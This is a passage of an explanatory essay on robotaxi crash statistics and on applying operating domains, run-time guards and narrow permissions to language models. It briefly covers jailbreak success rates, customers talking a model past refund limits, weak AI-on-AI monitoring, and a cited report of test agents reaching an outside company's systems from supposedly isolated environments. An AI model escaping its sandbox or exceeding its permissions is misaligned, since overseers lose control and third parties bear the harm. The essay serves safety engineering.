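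| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 4.06 | 0.7 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |

The first and last rates come from Teoh and colleagues, and the other two come from Waymo's benchmark. Any crash along the way lengthens the distance.

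A new city can thus provide decent evidence about injuries within months, while evidence about deaths may take years. The first results can be misleading, as they were in Austin. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

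Waymo's evidence from Atlanta is much more convincing for injuries than for serious crashes. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes there because it has had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance, and would have none roughly 15% of the time by chance.

Pooling all the cities can make a poor result in one of them hard to see. If Waymo's cars in Atlanta had caused injuries at the full human rate, the company-wide reduction would be 77% instead of 82%, and few readers would notice anything wrong. Six of the 11 cities have no published comparison.

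The software also changes over time. Waymo combines the miles driven by every version since it began driverless operation, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The crash rate is therefore an average over past software, much of it no longer in use. The August 2025 update that made cars drive past stopped school buses had little effect on this rate because none of those cars hit anyone.

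### Whether safer than average is safe enough

Koopman and Widen treat a low crash rate as only one of the constraints a safe car must meet, so a fleet that crashes less often than human drivers on average can still be unsafe, for instance if its cars repeatedly block fire engines.

Teoh and colleagues' results favour Waymo, but they write that a crash rate below the human one does not make a robotaxi service "safe", partly because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Britain's new law sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers directly, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an alert driver in simulated conflicts, but not in traffic.

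Waymo describes its statistics as an after-the-fact check on a decision it has already made through its safety case, and does not say that they settle the matter either.

The counterargument is that delaying driverless cars also harms people. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing automated cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting until they were much better. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers. Waymo's cars are already much better than human drivers, and the company estimates that its fleet prevents about one serious crash every eight days.

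This argument assumes that robotaxi trips replace human driving. If Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, its cars reduce total injuries as long as more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would otherwise have driven. The share is probably higher than that, even counting the miles the cars drive empty between passengers.

The case for not waiting is strong on surface streets in cities where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles, because the evidence there is strong. By Waymo's estimate, taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would result in about four more serious crashes. The argument is much weaker against California's freeway ban, because no published comparison shows that the cars had been preventing crashes on freeways.

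## Applying operating domains to general-purpose AI

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because everyone agrees on what the cars are for, but a general-purpose AI model has no single job. The best-known kind is the large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or summarise a contract. Several safety engineers have proposed giving such models operating domains too. They support the proposal with arguments and worked examples, but have no evidence comparable to the miles Waymo's cars have driven.

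### Khlaaf's proposal

Heidy Khlaaf proposed applying operating domains to general-purpose AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. She observed that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. She considers the risk "intractable" to assess for a model that can be used for almost anything, because each use has its own hazards and there are too many uses.

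She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. In her view, evaluators can assess one use of a general model without first working out how to test it on every conceivable task.

Khlaaf's operating domain has five categories:

1. **Application:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance. A model that will serve several fields needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.
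2. **People:** the users, but also the people the model makes judgements about, the people whose data went into it and anyone who is supposed to supervise it.
3. **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the model itself or the user interface.
4. **Protected characteristics:** race, age, disability and others.
5. **Assets:** what the organisation could lose, including data, money and computing equipment.

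She lists 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, counting only the main entries. Taking one from each category gives 108,528 combinations for an assessor to consider. Choosing a single application cuts this to 6,384. Many of those would be trivial, and a team could plausibly work through them all in groups.

One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancer from images. Its training data underrepresents some groups, and the program may miss a cancer on non-white skin or classify it as benign. She grades this hazard 2B, the second most severe of four levels and the second most frequent of five. The team would then propose remedies and grade the hazard again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remained.

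The grade is less exact than it looks. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, because a learned model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. A rating of "probable" is therefore a judgement, whereas Waymo's injury rate comes from counting crashes.

The example also shows how Khlaaf's categories differ from a car's operating domain, which lists the conditions in which the system should run. Much of her list instead concerns who could suffer harm and how. A hospital could turn the skin-cancer hazard into a limit by using the program only on light skin, but it would then deny the tool to its other patients. Excluding snow from a robotaxi's domain raises no such problem. Training the skin-cancer program on better data would be fairer than restricting its use.

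Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values. She treats alignment as a requirement for what the system should do. A system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. Tesla's Autopilot did so at Williston, where it worked as designed on an unsuitable road.

### Safety of the model and safety of its use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of work called AI safety. "Downstream" safety is traditional engineering, which judges a product in its context of use. Engineers identify a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose, and trace it to causes such as a sticking valve. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Developers test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human control, and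 they ask experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming).

The same machine can need different protection in different places. In a care home, a humanoid robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

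Car standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing its final use. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and they report that covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

They also question how to read the results of upstream tests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In some evaluations, jailbreaks succeeded tens of percent of the time, while traditional safety engineering may require fewer than one dangerous failure in a million operations. A jailbroken model that writes a rude poem is an embarrassment, but one that controls a syringe pump could kill someone, so whether the failure rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used. Upstream tests mostly leave this out.

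McDermid and colleagues think AI developers could learn from how engineers combine protections. A common-mode failure happens when several protections fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, together they miss one in 400. But if both rely on the same underlying model, they may miss the same requests, in which case the second filter adds nothing. The researchers are therefore sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI system's assessment of another, unless the two differ in design and training data.

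Engineers, in turn, could learn what these models can do and how they tend to fail, and could adopt the practice of retesting models as they change. One general weakness is distributional shift, where a model receives data unlike its training data. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, an engineer would turn this into specific questions, such as whether the road signs are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance.

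Some risks aren't confined to one context. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can use the model for anything. McDermid and colleagues would leave a ship's AI route planner to the maritime regulator and have national AI regulators look at dangers that cross sectors, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing together. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argues that "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). His argument works for a route planner but not for stolen weights, because a thief can use the model outside the system it came from.

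### Domains small enough to guard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that anyone can currently give strong assurance for a learned model. They would rather surround it with simpler components that engineers can fully understand. In a car, one such component might be a radar that triggers emergency braking. However, these simple components are crude and may intervene too often.

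The proposed remedy is the micro-ODD, a part of the operating domain small enough that one simple guard suits it. In dense traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may work well. On a highway, the guard needs a longer range, so it might use cameras without AI and slow the car instead of using emergency braking. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the guard.

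The detector then becomes critical. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that it may not need AI. That is plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open highway, but a freeway can turn into a construction site within a few metres, and Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to recognise that change.

A narrow purpose can also remove hazards. A medical advice system doesn't need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can make such requests impossible. The hazards of the underlying general model depend on how people use it, and any built-in protection has to work in every use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a general model should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application, even though this is harder to demonstrate.

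*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) brings operating limits into the wording of a safety case. The paper reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims developers make. In a constrained claim, the developer states that a system is safe only within specified bounds. In the paper's example, the system is safe when it receives only text, the text comes from internal sources and the users are authorised employees. If someone connects the system to the public internet, the claim no longer covers it.

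A stricter version, the envelope-constrained claim, also requires the system to detect when it has left its validated limits and move to a safe state, for example by stopping, doing less or handing over to a person. This safe state corresponds to a robotaxi's minimal risk condition, and reaching it also depends on run-time monitoring. No more than about a tenth of the studies linked their safety claims to monitoring after deployment.

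Lee and colleagues also separate limits that the surrounding design enforces, such as having no network connection, from limits that depend on the model's learned tendency to refuse. The NTSB drew a similar distinction between the limits Tesla's software enforced and those Tesla only wrote in the manual. A learned refusal is better than a sentence in a manual because it often works, but it can fail in the same situations as the rest of the model.

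### Whether a model can be safe without a stated use

Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, argues that a language model released to the public is unsafe unless its developer has said clearly what it is safe for, verified that it meets a relevant standard and told people not to use it for anything else. A metal rod, for example, can be rated for a certain load, length of time and range of temperatures, and tested against that rating. Language models had no comparable specification when the paper was published.

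One commenter replied that putting a rod in a car without a standard for it would be foolish, but the lack of a standard would not make the rod weaker. Another pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is dangerous, even though bears have no safety standard.

Manheim accepted that what is true differs from what anyone knows, and narrowed his title to say that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what being unsafe in that respect would mean.

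The narrower claim is much easier to defend. Waymo's flood incident in San Antonio shows why the original wording goes too far. A written limit on water depth would have given Waymo something to test and a reason to keep its cars away from floods, but it would not by itself have made the car any better at handling one. Testing without a standard also has some value. If experts try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence that making it do so is difficult, and Manheim supports such tests.

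A further comment was that safety methods for cars may not suit language models at all, because people know what cars are for, while the uses of language models emerged only after developers had built them. This objection is weaker once a company chooses one use for a model.

### A domain for a customer-service model

Suppose a furniture shop wants a language model to answer its customers online. The table compares a possible operating domain for the model with that of the imagined downtown robotaxi.

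| Attribute | Robotaxi | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything not listed is outside | The same |
| Place | Mapped downtown streets with a limit of 35 mph or less | No real counterpart; the chat window on the shop's website |
| Light | Daylight, or darkness with working street lamps | None |
| Weather | Dry, or rain under 2.5 mm an hour | None |
| Surface | Dry or wet, no standing water | None |
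| Speed | 35 mph in dry weather, 25 mph in rain | None |
| Others present | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, at junctions with signs or working lights | Customers signed in to their own accounts |
| Input | Not listed | Typed English; no images or files |
| Topics | Not listed | Orders, deliveries, returns and refunds |
| Data | Not listed | This customer's orders and the shop's published policies |
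| Tools | Not listed | Look up an order, book a return, refund up to £50 once per order |
| When outside | Reach a minimal risk condition | Hand over to a member of staff |

Light, weather and road surface don't apply to the model. The only equivalent of place is the channel through which customers reach the model, and they can use it from anywhere. The refund limit works like a speed limit, because it restricts how much damage a single mistake can do.

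A language model's operating domain has to specify input, topics, data and tools. A robotaxi's domain can leave these out because its builders have already settled them. The sensors and map supply the input and data, the car's job is to carry people along roads, and its tools are the steering, accelerator and brakes. A language model could discuss any subject and operate any software that someone connects to it, so a shop that uses one has to choose which subjects and software to allow.

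Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI model for an £80 refund and tells a moving story. If the refund software rejects anything over £50, the refund won't go through, however the model responds to the story. If the limit exists only in the model's written instructions, the customer may be able to persuade the model to exceed it. The software limit works much like a geofence, but it doesn't control the model's words. The model could still promise the customer £80, and the shop would have to honour the promise or withdraw it.

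Another customer writes that her new mattress smells of glue, her baby is coughing and she wants to send the mattress back. The return is on the list of topics, but the baby's cough is not. Ordinary software cannot reliably separate the two, so the shop needs a model to judge what a message is about. This limit is more like standing water than a geofence, because the system has to recognise it for itself. The model should book the return and tell her to ask a doctor about the cough rather than strictly refuse, just as a robotaxi should obey a police officer instead of stopping in the junction.

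The missing attributes can become relevant again when a language model controls a machine. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating domain for agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. Three of its five dimensions come from existing operating domains: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. The other two are governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy.

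One example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Staff have restricted one of them for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. The corridor to another is poorly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. If conditions fall outside the operating domain, the system restricts the plan or a person takes over.

Bensalem and colleagues also limit how independently an agent may act inside its domain by specifying its level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. A checkpoint would be useful on the shop's list too, such as a rule that a member of staff must look at any conversation in which the model has taken more than five actions.

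### What does not carry over from cars

A car acts on the world through a few physical quantities, mainly steering and acceleration. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* describes how engineers could exploit this by having an AI system drive while simpler, formally verified code blocks any action that would break a set of rules for not causing accidents. The proof would hold only if the sensors were correct and other road users behaved as assumed.

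A language model's output is much harder to restrict in this way because harm depends on what the words mean and who reads them. A sentence about mixing cleaning products could be a safety warning or an instruction. If each word-like unit can take 50,000 values, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 units, but the number alone isn't the obstacle, since a short rule can exclude an enormous set of replies. The essay on cars accepts that people would have to define what counts as safe before they could prove anything about dangers arising from an AI system's own autonomy.

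The uses of a general-purpose model are also open-ended. The furniture shop can define an operating domain because it wants the model to do only four things. A company that sells a general chatbot to the public has no such list, and any list it wrote would exclude uses that customers are paying for.

Users also push language models out of scope on purpose, whereas rain exposes a weakness in a robotaxi's sensors only by chance. People sometimes interfere with cars, for instance by altering a stop sign, but they have to be at the roadside to do it. Someone attacking a chatbot can try again with almost no effort. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A successful prompt can then spread to other users. Bensalem and colleagues cite a security benchmark for agents on which attacks succeeded more than 84% of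 the time.

The statistical methods that work for driverless fleets work less well for general-purpose AI. Waymo's past mileage helps predict how its cars will perform partly because next month's traffic will resemble last month's. But a model's failure rate among ordinary customers is a poor guide to its failure rate among people who are trying to make it fail.

A driverless car has no goal it could advance by leaving its operating area. However, AI agents being tested in July 2026 reached an outside company's systems from environments thought to be isolated, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR.

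### Why narrow permissions still help

These differences make an operating domain harder to enforce, but they also make narrow permissions more valuable. Withholding a permission limits the harm whether the cause is an honest mistake, a manipulative customer or something in the model that nobody understands. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, and in 1% of them the model wrongly pays the largest refund it can. The shop loses £5,000 a day if the limit is £50, and £50,000 if it is £500. The lower limit reduces the harm without making the model more reliable, just as a car with faulty perception does less harm at 25 mph than at 45.

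The shop can also widen the domain in stages, as Waymo does when it enters a city. The model might begin by drafting replies for staff to check, then answer delivery questions by itself, then issue refunds up to £10 and eventually up to £50. If it handles 3,000 refund requests without a wrong payment, the rule used for crash-free miles puts its error rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that future customers will resemble past ones, so it is a poor guide to an attack that nobody has tried yet. The shop therefore has to keep a refund limit even after a long clean record.

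The record can also go out of date even if the shop changes nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build on models owned by others, who may update them without notice. A robotaxi company owns its cars but not the streets, whereas the shop controls the tools and data but rents the model. After an update, it would be sensible to go back a stage and test again, since Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update.

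A narrow domain reduces exposure only where someone applies it. The furniture shop's limits don't apply when another company gives the same model more tools and fewer restrictions, or when someone steals a copy. The developer therefore still has to test what the model itself can do.
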